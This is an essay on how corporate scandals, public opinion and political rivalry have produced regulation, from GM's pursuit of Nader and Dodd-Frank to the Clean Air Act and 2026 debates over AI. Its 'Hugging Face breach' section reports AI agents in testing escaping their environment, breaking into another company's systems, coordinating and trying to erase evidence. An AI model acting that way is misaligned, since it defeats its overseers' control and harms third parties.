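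Nader had asked for five things in his February testimony: federal standards with inspection, a federal research facility, help for states to investigate crashes, better statistics, and information for buyers. He got most of this in some form, although Congress only ordered a study of the need for research and testing facilities. Congress left out the criminal penalties he wanted for knowing violations. Fines were limited to $1,000 per violation and $400,000 for a related series, which was about what GM made in profit every two hours.

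The carmakers had misjudged their position for most of this period. They were used to settling safety questions with sympathetic officials and with groups they helped fund, and in 1966 they still hoped to. They proposed that federal officials work through the Vehicle Equipment Safety Commission, an interstate body that the industry had helped pay to promote. The Justice Department told Magnuson's committee that this would leave the timing of new safety devices largely to the industry, and the Senate rejected the proposal. The companies spent the spring trying to weaken Johnson's original bill, although it was probably the best offer they were going to get.

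They also seem to have believed their own slogan. Automotive Fleet's *Editor's Report*, a trade column of the time, insisted that the public did not want a safe car because safety brought no status. By September the trade paper *Automotive News* was complaining that the law was much stronger than anyone could have imagined 15 months earlier. John Bugas, the Ford vice president who had spoken for the industry at the hearings, called the law "constructive legislation."

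None of this happened because carmakers lacked money. They had recently promised $10 million for a safety research institute at the University of Michigan, and GM had given $1 million to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a gift Kennedy dismissed as a publicity stunt.

### What the scandal added

Some federal law was likely even without the detectives. Johnson had promised a proposal in January, and *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* had endorsed federal action in editorials before Nader testified. In late January the secretary of commerce, a former GM director, warned car executives that the government would act if the public lost confidence in them. According to Whyte, GM's sales dropped sharply in February, a month before the detectives made the news. An essay in *The New York Review of Books* said at the time that the revolt against the carmakers had been developing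 for a long time.

When a bill passes by 76 to 0, no single event can have supplied the deciding vote. But the unanimous votes don't show how close the bill came to being weakened or delayed, because legislators who dislike a popular bill often fight over amendments and give up before the final vote.

There is better evidence that the scandal made the law stronger. Whyte quotes Dan Cordtz, who covered the story for *Fortune*. Cordtz found that many of the bill's supporters thought GM's conduct was the most important reason Congress was ready for a tough bill. Elizabeth Drew, in *The Atlantic*, described politicians competing for the lead in a "political car-safety derby." The Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2022) calls the final law much more rigorous than the administration's original bill.

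Still, these are the impressions of people close to the events, and some pressure for a tougher bill came from elsewhere. Ribicoff had been attacking the industry for a year, and Magnuson's committee heard 40 witnesses in seven hearings of its own. Time's essay, written just after Roche's apology, predicted that Johnson would "doubtless get his way" on the slower timetable, which suggests that the scandal had not made a strong law inevitable.

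The scandal probably also helped the law pass faster. Roberts had needed more than five years to pass a rule covering only the government's own cars. Congress took six months to regulate everyone's cars, and the Senate debated this bill and its companion for only six hours. But the midterm elections of November 1966 also set a deadline, and the Democrats had very large majorities, so the bill might have moved quickly anyway. Overall, the scandal seems to have mattered most for how strong the law was, less for how fast it passed, and least for whether it passed at all.

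In *Setting the Agenda in the U.S. Senate* (1977), political scientist Jack Walker studied why senators take up some problems and leave others alone. For road safety, he compared deaths per 100 million miles driven, the amount of technical writing for specialists, and the subject's space in the *New York Times* index. He did the same for safety in coal mines and other workplaces, on which Congress legislated in 1969 and 1970. He argued that senators who are free to choose an issue look for one that affects many people, has convincing evidence behind it, and has an easily understood solution.

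Deaths alone can't explain why Congress acted in 1966. Traffic accidents killed well over 30,000 people a year through the 1950s. In January 1962, Sports Illustrated's *The Safety Enigma* claimed that Americans had never said or done so much about the problem, but no federal law on car design followed. Deaths per mile fell by about half between 1940 and 1962. They then rose from 5.3 per 100 million miles in 1962 to 5.7 in 1964, and Ribicoff opened his hearings with those figures.

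Nader thought the death rate per mile was the wrong measure, because it made the three E's look more successful than they were. Traffic deaths per 100,000 people were 26.1 in 1940 and still 24.9 in 1964. Each mile of driving had become safer, but a person was about as likely to die in traffic in any given year. The National Safety Council's statistician replied, also correctly, that miles measure how much danger people expose themselves to. By either measure, though, the death rate had stopped improving.

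Crash research did the most to make the issue attractive by Walker's criteria. It provided the evidence, and a padded dashboard is an easy solution to understand. The timing fits this, since Ribicoff chose the issue more than a year before GM's use of detectives became known. The scandal then brought news coverage to an issue that specialists had spent a decade preparing.

### Whyte's case against the campaign

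Whyte calls GM's use of detectives "a stupid move," but he argues that the campaign treated the industry unfairly and that this harmed the country.

The Corvair is Whyte's best example. The new federal safety agency later tested the car and concluded that it handled at least as well as some other cars of the time, and that its design did not create an abnormal risk of losing control or rolling over. The people who sued GM over the Corvair lost, dropped their cases or settled for small amounts. Whyte complains that Nader has never admitted to being wrong.

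These findings seriously undermine Nader's first chapter. They weaken the case for the law less, because it rested mainly on what happens to people inside any car that crashes. Time reported that the steering wheel alone accounted for a fifth of passenger deaths, a danger unrelated to the Corvair's suspension. Finding the Corvair "at least as good as" some other cars also does little to answer the complaint that cars in general were too dangerous.

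Whyte's second charge is that Nader was not a lone outsider. Nader advised the subcommittee on what to ask GM and later appeared before it as an independent witness, and the Labor Department had paid him while he did some of this work. This is a fair criticism of how Ribicoff ran the hearings. It is also a useful correction to the legend, because Nader had the support of two government offices even though he had no money.

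Whyte also says that members of Congress voted to punish GM and cared little whether the law would work. That may well be true of many of them, but a law can be good even if legislators passed it for poor reasons.

Whyte's largest claim is that Nader's victory did lasting harm. GM's share price fell from $105 to $66 during 1966, and Whyte argues that the company never recovered its confidence, became afraid to innovate, and lost ground to imports. He also traces a wave of consumer and environmental regulation, and part of the later growth in lawsuits, to the victory. But the Dow Jones index fell by almost a fifth in 1966, so the wider market decline accounts for about half of GM's loss. GM's later troubles had many possible causes, including the oil crisis of 1973 and better Japanese cars. And if carmakers had already adopted nearly everything the doctors wanted, as Whyte says, the first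 federal standards can't have been very expensive to meet. Whyte could reply that the attacks on GM's reputation did the damage, but that is a complaint about the campaign more than about the law.

Supporters of the law respond by citing the lives it saved. Nader wrote in 2021 that the total since 1966 was over four million. That is roughly the result of applying the 1966 death rate to all the miles Americans have driven since, so it includes lives saved by better roads and medicine. Nader's biographer Justin Martin is more cautious in *How Ralph Nader Changed Car Safety in America* (Daugherty, 2026). He says belts, padded dashboards and collapsible steering columns might have become standard eventually, but the campaign made it happen sooner.

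## When a corporate scandal leads to regulation

Congress already had a car safety bill when the scandal over General Motors' detectives broke. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon built a general theory around this kind of timing. He described three things that develop more or less separately: the problems officials worry about, the proposals specialists have worked out, and the politics of the moment, such as the public mood or the result of the last election. A law becomes possible when the three come together, which Kingdon called a policy window. Windows tend to close quickly, so a policy entrepreneur needs a proposal ready beforehand.

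A focusing event, meaning a sudden event that draws public attention to a problem, can open a policy window. Kingdon used the term loosely, to cover crises, disasters, powerful symbols and even a politician's personal experience. He doubted that such events achieve much alone, and thought they mostly reinforce a worry that officials already have.

Thomas Birkland, who studied disasters such as earthquakes and oil spills, wanted a definition narrow enough to test. *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, 2026) quotes his definition, which requires an event to be sudden and fairly rare. The event must also do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and the harm must fall on a particular place or group. Finally, the public and policymakers must learn of the event at the same time. The General Motors affair does not meet this last condition, because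 Senator Ribicoff's office knew about the detectives weeks before the newspapers did.

Culpepper and colleagues drop the requirements about where the harm falls and who learns of it first from the definition of a focusing event. They argue that the 2008 crash still qualifies even though Goldman Sachs saw it coming before the public did. Their looser definition includes corporate scandals, but it also makes it easier to call something a focusing event only after it has led to a law.

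### Anger as a substitute for organization

Pepper Culpepper of Oxford and Taeku Lee of Harvard argue in their book *Billionaire Backlash* (2026) that scandals can lead to regulation. They start from the political scientist V. O. Key, who wrote in 1961 that latent opinion is about the only kind that makes politicians anxious. Politicians can read the polls and know what activists and lobbyists want, but they can't be sure what the rest of the public would do if something stirred it up.

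In the interview *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?* (Grossmann, 2026), Lee explains that a scandal can stir up the public in two ways. It gives millions of people the same simple story at the same time, so each knows that the others have heard it too, and it makes them angry. In 2010, most voters could judge a bank that cheated its clients, even though few could have said how an investment bank should manage conflicts of interest.

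Culpepper and Lee think this works best on "hard" issues, where people have to work out what they want, and badly on "easy" ones, where they already have a gut reaction or follow their party. They also expect corporate scandals to have more effect than political ones, because American voters now interpret a politician's misconduct according to party, but most people don't associate Wells Fargo or Google with one. Even after a corporate scandal, someone has to turn the public's anger into a bill.

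### Why the financial crisis was not enough

The idea developed during research on the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American response to the financial crisis. The worst crash since the 1930s was not enough of a focusing event on its own. By April 2010 some of the anger had faded, and Senate Republicans were using the filibuster, which takes 60 votes to end, to extract concessions.

Carl Levin, a Democrat from Michigan who chaired a subcommittee with subpoena power, had demanded Goldman's emails. Culpepper says the bank handed over two million, believing nobody would get through them all. Levin's staff read them all and found employees using an obscenity for an investment the bank was selling to its own clients. On April 27 Levin questioned Goldman executives for 11 hours, and asked the chief financial officer, David Viniar, whether he felt anything when he read such messages. "I think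 that's very unfortunate to have on email," Viniar replied. According to Prospect's *A right good scandal* (2026), a review of the book, the filibuster collapsed almost overnight, and Dodd-Frank became law within three months.

Blocking the bill had begun to look like siding with Goldman, but Culpepper and Lee stress that nobody in Congress changed their mind about it. Only three Republican senators voted for the final version.

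The timing fits their account well, although other things were happening that month. The Securities and Exchange Commission had sued Goldman for fraud 11 days before the hearing. The House had passed its own bill in December, and the Republicans' chief negotiator said he had won assurances about bailouts. Some law would probably have passed anyway, but the hearing seems to have sped it up. Culpepper also credits the scandal with stricter limits on banks' trading for their own profit. The General Motors scandal had a similar effect on car safety law.

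The leaks by Edward Snowden in June 2013 offer a better test, because the same revelations reached two governments at different stages of lawmaking. The leaks showed that big technology companies had been sharing users' data with American intelligence. In Brussels, a strict privacy law was in trouble, with more than 3,000 amendments proposed, and the European commissioner in charge relaunched it as the answer to Snowden. The European Parliament passed it the following March with ten votes against. The Obama administration had no bill ready. When it finally produced one, after consulting the technology companies, neither they nor privacy advocates liked it, and it never became law. The comparison is imperfect because the leaks embarrassed Obama's own intelligence agency as well as the companies.

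### Testing scandals on readers

Case histories can't show whether scandals change what voters want, because voters may have wanted the same things beforehand. Culpepper, Lee and several coauthors therefore ran experiments in which they randomly assigned some participants to read about a scandal.

In the first study, *Banklash*, Culpepper, Jung and Lee surveyed 27,673 people in Australia, France, Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States in 2020. About 17,500 of them took a second survey, in which each read one of eight short articles. Five of the articles described a real scandal at a big bank in the reader's country. One of these told the story plainly, two added comments from a left-wing or right-wing party, one blamed cozy relations between banks and government, and one followed a particular victim. A control group read about an ordinary company such as Office Depot.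 Everyone then answered six questions about financial regulation, and the researchers combined the answers into a five-point scale.

All five scandal articles increased support for regulation, by 0.10 to 0.13 points. This is a small effect, roughly 15 percent of the standard deviation, which measures how much people's answers vary. With the five articles combined, the effect was clear in four countries but not in Switzerland or the United Kingdom. When the researchers tried again later that year with different scandals, the average effect fell to 0.06 points. This time there was an effect in the United Kingdom but not in Germany or the United States. The researchers attributed the missing American effect partly to the heated election campaign of September 2020, which suggests that scandals may do less to build support for regulation in an election year.

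The second experiment used the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, in which a political consultancy obtained private information on as many as 87 million Facebook users. In March 2023 Culpepper and colleagues surveyed people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Ten days later they invited the respondents back to read about either the scandal or an ordinary retailer, and 3,986 people completed both surveys.

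| Effect of reading about Cambridge Analytica | Change on a five-point scale |
|---|---|
| Support for regulating technology companies, United States | +0.32 |
| Support for regulating technology companies, United Kingdom | +0.10 |
| Personal importance of the issue, all four countries | +0.44 |
| Anger, all four countries | +1.58 |

Support rose in France and Germany too, and people on the left and right reacted about equally. Support rose more among readers who started out less angry at technology companies, so the article did more than excite people who already agreed with it. Among centrists and conservatives who read it, strong support for regulation rose from 36 to 50 percent. That figure compares the same readers before and after, without the control group, so it is less reliable than the others.

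The researchers also calculate that anger explains nearly all of the effect. This is harder to establish, because they randomly assigned the articles but not the anger. Something else in the article, such as its mention that Facebook had escaped legal liability, could have made readers both angrier and more supportive of regulation.

Neither experiment shows how long the effects last. Participants answered right after reading the article, and nobody gave them the company's side. Outside an experiment, many of them would have skipped the article. The Facebook study also asked whether people intended to sign a petition or contact a politician, and stating an intention takes less effort than acting on it. Even so, the effect on intentions was clear only in Germany and the United States.

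A change in opinion may also produce no law. Americans responded to the Cambridge Analytica article at least as strongly as anyone else in the study, yet Congress has never passed a general privacy law. California passed one in 2018. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, was working to put a privacy measure on the ballot when the scandal broke, and legislators passed their own version because they would be able to amend it later. In 2020, Mactaggart put a stricter law on the ballot that legislators could strengthen but not weaken, and it won about 56 percent of the vote.

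### Exxon and FTX

In 2015 *Inside Climate News* revealed that Exxon's scientists had been building good models of global warming since the late 1970s, while the company kept stressing the uncertainty in public. The scandal had a clear villain and documentary proof, but it had no visible effect on American climate policy. In a later survey experiment, reading about it made British, French and German people want more climate regulation. In the United States it had that effect on Democrats but not Republicans. Culpepper and Lee's explanation is that climate change had become an easy issue for Americans, who were unusually sure that they already understood it.

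The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022 after its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, bet customers' money through another of his companies. Cryptocurrency should have been an ideal hard issue, since more than 70 percent of people told Culpepper and Lee that they didn't know much about it. Voters in both parties agreed that Bankman-Fried was guilty of fraud. But left-leaning outlets blamed a lack of rules, while right-leaning ones blamed Bankman-Fried, who was also a large donor to Democrats. Prospect reports that 31 percent of Democrats and 14 percent of Republicans thought weak regulation had caused the collapse.

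Both explanations are reasonable, but together they make the theory hard to refute. If a scandal fails on an easy issue, one can say people had already made up their minds, and if it fails on a hard one, that the media divided them. Lee acknowledged to Grossmann that the average effect across all scandals might not be very big. He and Culpepper want to show what is possible, which is a fair aim for a book but doesn't help a movement estimate its odds.

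Prospect adds that the book's best examples are at least ten years old, and that because of partisan media, a whole country may no longer be able to get angry about the same thing. California's privacy laws are more recent, but neither had to pass Congress.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

The AI episode that most resembles General Motors' pursuit of Nader took place in 2025, when OpenAI used a lawsuit Elon Musk had brought against it to subpoena several nonprofits that had criticized the company. One was Encode, a small organization that had campaigned for California's AI safety law. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, wrote on X in October that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home at dinnertime with a demand for documents, including his private messages about the bill. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side and that the company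 wanted to know who was funding it. NBC News and other outlets covered the dispute, and a senior OpenAI employee publicly criticized the subpoenas.

Large companies taking legal action against tiny nonprofits make a fairly good story. But a subpoena is lawful, and the recipient can challenge it in court, whereas General Motors' detectives lied to Nader's friends about why they were asking questions. No senator made OpenAI's chief executive apologize on television. The story also came too late to help the California bill, which the governor had signed 11 days before Calvin's post.

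### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic announced a similar escape at about the same time. Both companies paused some of their tests, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

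Much more came out in late August, when OpenAI published a technical report and two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, summarized the reports for *Fortune*. According to his article, *The people building the most powerful AI* (Carson, 2026), a series of incidents from May to July ended with hundreds of AI agents working together to escape. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and tried to erase the evidence. He also writes that OpenAI decided what the outside investigators could look at.

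*OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach* (Solender and Curi, 2026) calls the breach a turning point in the history of AI. The article also reports that on September 10 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, opened an investigation and gave OpenAI until October 1 to answer 16 questions. Hawley called it "reckless" that the company had not taken more drastic action once its researchers knew what the agents were doing, and he complained that its report left out important details. On the same day Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator from Maryland, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models. OpenAI answered that it had already published a detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

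The senators acted about seven weeks after the disclosure, but only two days after something else had alarmed Congress.

### Coxon's resignation

On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself, and wrote that people in the industry believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Several researchers still at Anthropic then said publicly that they also thought AI could cause human extinction.

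Coxon's warning was news because it showed that insiders held this view and would state it under their own names, and because he had given up his shares in the company to do so. He revealed no secret document or new incident. Most coverage focused on the warning, but within two days Bolt (2026) cast doubt on the messenger on the conservative site Townhall, promising readers a "more complicated" account in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*. One article doesn't amount to a partisan split, though the FTX story divided along similar lines.

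Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for action that week (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Three senators, two of them Republicans, were negotiating a safety bill. People close to the talks said Coxon's resignation was a large part of the motive (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

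But the House had only four working days left before the November election, and its Republican leaders showed no sign of hurrying. On September 14, President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). By September 29, the Senate talks had stalled, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that no committee would act before the election.

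Three weeks is a short time, and the car safety law passed six months after General Motors' confession. The bigger difference is that in 1966 and 2010 the president wanted a law and a bill was already going through Congress.

### Is there a wrongdoer and a victim?

| Event | Wrongdoer | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| General Motors' detectives, 1966 | General Motors | Ralph Nader |
| Goldman Sachs hearing, 2010 | Goldman Sachs | Its clients |
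| Subpoenas to critics, 2025 | OpenAI, though it used a lawful procedure | Small nonprofits |
| Hugging Face breach, 2026 | OpenAI, for carelessness | Another AI company |
| Coxon's resignation, 2026 | Companies racing each other | Nobody yet |

The breach comes closest to the older pattern, but few voters will sympathize with Hugging Face. Carson, who wants Congress to act on the breach, describes it as a warning that came before any real-world harm. Coxon warns of harm that could affect everyone on earth but does not identify a particular victim.

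The bank experiment tested whether an article about a particular victim raises support for regulation more than a plain one does. The victim's article raised support by 0.11 points and the plain one by 0.10, which surprised Lee, a former organizer who had expected victims' stories to be more powerful. But even the plain article described a bank mistreating its customers, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to a scandal that had hurt no one.

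The lack of a clear wrongdoer is a more serious difficulty, because the AI companies have joined in the alarm. The day after Coxon's post, OpenAI was urging congressional offices to pass AI safety legislation. Within days, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had both said development should slow down and promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. A senator who blocked the financial bill in 2010 seemed to be protecting Goldman, but one who blocks an AI bill can claim to be protecting American innovation and point out that OpenAI is asking for the law.

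A corporate scandal usually also involves something the company was hiding. OpenAI announced the breach itself, which makes the company harder to cast as a villain, although it chose what to leave out of its report. Hawley has asked for a wide range of internal documents. His subcommittee belongs to the same Senate committee, since renamed, as Ribicoff's and Levin's did. If the documents show that managers ignored warnings, they could do more political damage than the breach did. The public had known about the banks' losses for well over a year before Levin read out Goldman's emails.

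## Public opinion and competition between politicians

Congress passed the Clean Air Act of 1970 after many more Americans had become worried about pollution, and when two likely rivals for the presidency were competing to look tough on it. There had been no scandal like the ones over General Motors' detectives or Goldman's emails, and the law did not closely follow a disaster. In 1948, polluted air trapped over Donora, Pennsylvania, for five days killed 20 people. A similar episode in New York City killed an estimated 168 people in 1966. Congress passed only weak laws in the years of those two disasters.

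### Five years of rising concern

Between 1965 and 1970, the share of Americans who considered air pollution a somewhat or very serious problem rose from 28 to 69 percent. Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke cite these Opinion Research Corporation polls in a Salon excerpt from their book *Struggling for Air*. In the company's other polls, the share was 48 percent in 1966, 53 percent in 1967 and 55 percent in 1968, so more than half of the increase came at least two years before the first Earth Day.

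People can think a problem is serious without wanting the government to deal with it first. Gallup came closer to measuring salience, or how important people think an issue is, by asking which three national problems from a list the government should concentrate on. The share choosing air and water pollution rose from 17 percent in 1965 to 53 percent in 1970.

J. Clarence Davies, a political scientist at Princeton, thought the postwar boom explained the change. Economic growth had produced more pollution and made people comfortable enough to worry about it.

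Public concern alone did not produce a strong law. In 1967, about half of Americans already thought air pollution was serious, but Congress passed an Air Quality Act that year that Revesz and Lienke call largely ineffectual.

### Earth Day

In 1969 Gaylord Nelson, a Democratic senator from Wisconsin, proposed a national "teach-in" on the environment. According to *Earth Day 1970*, The Daily Climate's interview with the organizer Denis Hayes, Hayes was a student at Harvard when he flew to Washington for a 15-minute courtesy meeting with Nelson. The meeting lasted more than two hours, and Hayes went home with permission to organize the teach-in in Boston. A few days later Nelson's chief of staff asked him to drop out and organize it nationwide.

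Earth Day's national office had little money. Hayes later said that its largest donor by far was the United Auto Workers, whose members built the cars that the Clean Air Act would soon regulate. The big conservation groups did little to promote the day, and most of the work was local. In Albion, Michigan, residents cleaned up a stretch of the Kalamazoo River, while students smashed cans, sold the aluminum ones for scrap and sent the rest back to the manufacturers.

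Between 20 and 25 million people, or about one American in ten, took part in the first Earth Day on April 22, 1970, according to *Every Day is Earth Day* (Hungerman and Moorthy, 2021). They included students at about 2,000 colleges and 10,000 high schools. The organizers had chosen a Wednesday late enough for decent weather, after most spring breaks but before the end of the school year.

President Nixon proposed a clean air bill two months before Earth Day, so Earth Day can't have put clean air on the agenda in Washington. But it could have made politicians more afraid of looking weak on the issue.

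### Nixon and Muskie

Nixon did not share the public's concern. William Ruckelshaus, the first head of the Environmental Protection Agency, recalled that Nixon thought the environmental movement reflected weaknesses in the American character. But Nixon wanted a second term, and his most likely opponent in 1972 was Edmund Muskie, a Democratic senator from Maine. Muskie chaired the Senate subcommittee on air and water pollution, which had earned him the nickname "Mr. Clean."

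| Date | Move |
|---|---|
| December 1969 | Muskie proposes modest changes to the 1967 law |
| February 1970 | Nixon proposes a stronger bill, with binding national air quality standards |
| May 1970 | Nader's researchers attack Muskie in *Vanishing Air* |
| June 1970 | The House passes a bill close to Nixon's, 374 to 1 |
| September 1970 | The Senate passes a much stricter bill from Muskie's subcommittee, 73 to 0 |
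| December 18, 1970 | Both chambers pass the final law by voice vote |
| December 31, 1970 | Nixon signs it |

In his State of the Union address, Nixon promised the "most comprehensive and costly program of pollution control in America's history," apparently treating the high cost as a selling point. His February message to Congress had 37 points, 23 of them proposals for legislation.

*Vanishing Air* was written by young researchers working for Ralph Nader under John Esposito. It mocked Nixon for taking up environmentalism once it was popular, but it did more damage to Muskie. It called him the chief architect of the "disastrous" 1967 act and said he no longer deserved his reputation as the Senate's leader on pollution. Nader had used the same technique on legislators who voted against consumers. It may have worked especially well on Muskie because his reputation on pollution was his main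 advantage over Nixon.

That summer, Muskie's subcommittee kept the structure of Nixon's bill but tightened the standards and deadlines. It also added the 90 percent cut in emissions from new cars, which carmakers did not yet know how to achieve. Melnick attributes the change to Nixon's bill and to criticism from public interest groups. The effects of the bill and the criticism are hard to separate because Muskie had only a few months to respond to both.

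The House and Senate then had to agree on one text. The car industry lobbied hard for weaker standards and the White House pressed for a milder law, but the final version stayed close to the Senate's. Nixon did not invite Muskie to the ceremony where he signed it.

### The politicians' dilemma

E. Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian tried to explain laws like this one in *Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution* (1985). They thought environmental groups were too weak to have won such a strict law alone, so their explanation begins with the carmakers, who had come to want federal regulation.

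In the mid-1960s California required exhaust controls on new cars, and New York and other states were preparing their own rules. Carmakers did not want to build a different car for each state, so they came to accept national standards and wanted Congress to stop states from setting their own. In 1967 Congress barred every state except California, which had started first, from setting its own standards. Carmakers much preferred the resulting two sets of rules to the 50 they could have faced.

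Giving the federal government sole control over the rules for new cars in 49 states protected carmakers from state regulation but not from Congress. National politicians could now get credit for making the rules stricter.

Elliott, Ackerman and Millian compared the events that followed to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people acting in their own interest both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose Nixon and Muskie both preferred a moderate law, which would win them some credit and make few enemies in industry. The table shows each man's political gain in made-up points, with Nixon's first.

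| | Muskie backs a moderate law | Muskie backs a strict law |
|---|---|---|
| **Nixon backs a moderate law** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Nixon backs a strict law** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Muskie backs a moderate law, Nixon gets 4 points for backing a strict one and 3 for backing a moderate one. If Muskie backs a strict law, Nixon gets 2 points for backing a strict one and 1 for backing a moderate one. Nixon therefore does better by backing a strict law in either case. Muskie faces the same choice, so both back a strict law and get 2 points each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had backed a moderate one.

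The theory explains why the law became stricter with each round and why hardly anyone voted against it. It doesn't explain as well why Nixon's White House tried to weaken the bill in the House-Senate negotiations that fall. Nixon seems to have competed with Muskie in public but helped the industry when voters weren't watching.

Melnick is wary of theories that credit business with environmental laws. He argues that when companies back the least objectionable option, they may simply have accepted that some regulation is coming. This fits the carmakers, who wanted a single federal standard but fought the one that was adopted.

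Johnston (2014), in *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization*, argues instead that older, heavily developed states were already moving toward regulation, and that federal minimum standards kept less developed states from using lax rules to compete with them. This might explain why senators from industrial states wanted a federal law. It doesn't readily explain the vote of 73 to 0, since many of the senators who voted for the law came from states it would have put at a disadvantage.

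Melnick thinks divided government encourages this kind of bidding, because each party wants credit for a popular law and hopes to blame the other if it fails. The 1980s suggest that bidding also requires a president who is willing to propose a bill. A Republican was president, Democrats controlled the House, and polls showed strong support for environmental protection. Nearly every Congress considered amending the Clean Air Act, but none succeeded until 1990. By then George H. W. Bush had promised to be the "Environmental President" and had proposed a bill, which Democrats made stricter, much as Muskie had done.

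### Rain on Earth Day

Towns with lively Earth Day events probably cared more about the environment to begin with, so comparing them with other towns can't show what the day achieved. Hungerman and Moorthy instead compared counties by their rainfall on April 22, 1970. Rain keeps people at home, and whether it rained that day should have had nothing to do with how much a county's residents already cared about the environment. They calculated how far each county's rainfall differed from its average for the date, then looked for differences between counties in later decades.

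They first used national surveys from 1977 to 1993 that asked whether the country spent too little, too much or the right amount on the environment. Among people who had been under 20 on Earth Day, those in places where it had rained that day supported spending less. Four extra millimeters of rain, a typical difference between places, lowered their support by 0.08 standard deviations. Each millimeter reduced support about as much as being a year older did. The effect across all ages was smaller and less certain.

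They also found more carbon monoxide in the air of counties where more rain fell on Earth Day. A typical difference in rainfall was associated with about 0.115 parts per million more of the gas over the next two decades, or 4% of the general decline in that period. The effect became statistically clear only about five years after Earth Day, by which time many of the students were driving.

The third result is harder to believe. Ten extra millimeters of rain on Earth Day was associated with a 0.3 percentage point increase in the share of babies born with congenital abnormalities in the 1980s. Only about 1 percent of babies had such abnormalities, so this is a very large effect for one day's rain.

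Hungerman and Moorthy ran several checks. Rain on other days that April generally had no effect, nor did rain on April 22 in other years. They also found no effect on pollutants such as ozone, which can drift hundreds of miles from their source.

The weakest part of the study is the link between rain and turnout. The only suitable survey from the period covered 1,300 young adults, and just 48 remembered joining a demonstration or protest in 1970. Four millimeters of rain lowered that share by slightly less than one percentage point, but the result depends on how the calculation is set up. Rain may also have shortened events or reduced local news coverage, which the survey would not measure.

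The method can't show whether Earth Day helped pass the Clean Air Act, because the act applied in rainy and dry counties alike. But the finding casts doubt on the view that Earth Day's effect on attitudes soon faded. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs used the environment as his main example of an issue that the public takes up and then gradually drops. If Hungerman and Moorthy are right, Earth Day had a small but lasting effect on people who were children at the time. That would matter most to a campaign likely to last for decades, as the one against tobacco did.

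### Proposition 99

In about half the states, citizens can put a proposed law on the ballot, so supporters of a popular cause can sometimes pass a law without politicians. California's legislature had left the cigarette tax at 10 cents a pack since 1967. In 1988 health charities, doctors, hospitals and environmental groups put Proposition 99 on the ballot. Voters approved it, raising the tax by 25 cents a pack and dividing the money among medical care, education about smoking, research and the environment.

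Tobacco companies spent about $21 million to defeat Proposition 99, while its supporters spent less than $2 million. The companies' advertisements warned that a higher tobacco tax would encourage smuggling and gang crime. The measure passed with 58 percent of the vote.

Supporters of Proposition 99, California's tobacco tax measure, won despite being outspent by more than ten to one. The tobacco industry clearly tried hard to defeat it, while nobody can say with confidence that the carmakers were trying hard in 1966. But the tobacco industry had defeated California ballot measures to restrict smoking in public places in 1978 and 1980, and Proposition 99 had two unusual advantages. Most voters did not smoke, so they were voting for a tax that other people would pay. Some members of the coalition also expected a share of the revenue, an incentive that most public-interest campaigns can't offer.

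### What Americans think about AI

Public opinion in 2026 favored the safety movement on the broad question of whether AI needs more control. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. In the survey, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. Majorities of both parties said too fast (76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans).

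According to Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71 percent of registered voters preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails on AI. Our World in Data, a research site, compared five surveys in November and found that in all of them, more Americans viewed AI negatively than positively.

As Gilens and Page found, support on this scale doesn't guarantee a law. The number of people who would change their vote over AI matters more, and estimates of it depend heavily on the question asked. Alex Lundry, a pollster, collected several versions of the question after the midterm elections of November 3. The last three rows of the table come from a survey by TrueDot.ai that OpenAI paid for.

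| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| NBC exit poll: were AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in your vote for Congress? | 56% |
| AP Voter Poll: were AI data centers "crucial"? | About 25% |
| TrueDot: how much did candidates' positions on data centers influence your vote? | 57% said "a lot" or "some" |
| TrueDot: did they influence your vote at all? (If yes, how much?) | 33% said they had an influence |
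| TrueDot: what was the most important issue in your vote? | 3% said data centers |

The TrueDot survey asked a random half of its sample the direct question and let the other half first say that data centers had made no difference. In *Data Center Doldrums*, Lundry (2026) concludes that many people will say any issue mattered somewhat if a pollster asks how much it mattered. OpenAI had an interest in a low number, but the gap between the two halves is hard to dismiss because respondents were assigned at random.

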